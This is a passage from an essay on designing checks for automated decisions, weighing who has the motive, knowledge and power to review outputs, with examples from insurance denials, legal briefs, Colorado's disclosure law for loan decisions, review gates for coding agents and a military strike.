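The objection rules out any plan that gives sign-off to the person with the strongest motive to check. Patients can't approve their own insurance claims, because they would also gain by approving wrong ones. The objection is weaker against a plan that gives that person the duty to check but leaves the decision to someone else. An opposing lawyer can't throw out a brief, but can read it, look up its citations and report problems to a judge, who can throw it out. This works because the other side can see the brief, the opposing lawyer has legal training, and a neutral judge rules on the challenge before deciding the case.

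Other settings could copy parts of this. An insurer could send a proposed denial and the reasons for it to the patient's doctor, then wait a few days before it took effect. The doctor knows the patient and has no quota of denials to meet. But the doctor would also have a reason to defend treatment they ordered, so the insurer's reviewer, or an outside one, would still have to decide. Urgent treatment could go ahead during the wait.

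A right to object is worth little if the output takes effect anyway. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the agent carries on, from a gate that prevents the next step. It recommends assigning responsibility "only where control exists". A paid checker might therefore need the power to hold an output for a limited time. Since a hold delays other people's work, the checker should face some penalty for unjustified holds. Otherwise they will be able to block outputs without consequence, as an insurance doctor can when denying claims.

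A reviewer's lack of knowledge is harder to fix than a lack of power. A stake in the outcome can motivate a reviewer to learn, but it doesn't give them access to records that another company keeps secret. Colorado's law entitles a reviewer to learn the main factors behind an output, but lets the developer withhold source code and other trade secrets. Knowing the main factors may be enough to notice that a loan decision relied on the wrong income, but not that the system treats certain job histories unfairly. Discovering that requires comparing many decisions, and usually only the employer and the developer have the data.

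Sometimes no single person has the motive, the knowledge and the power. The officer who approved the strike in Minab had the power to stop it, the families had the motive, and someone with a recent image could have had the knowledge. The duty then belongs with whoever can change the conditions of the check, such as a commander who can require recent images and accept fewer strikes per day, even if that person never sees the output.
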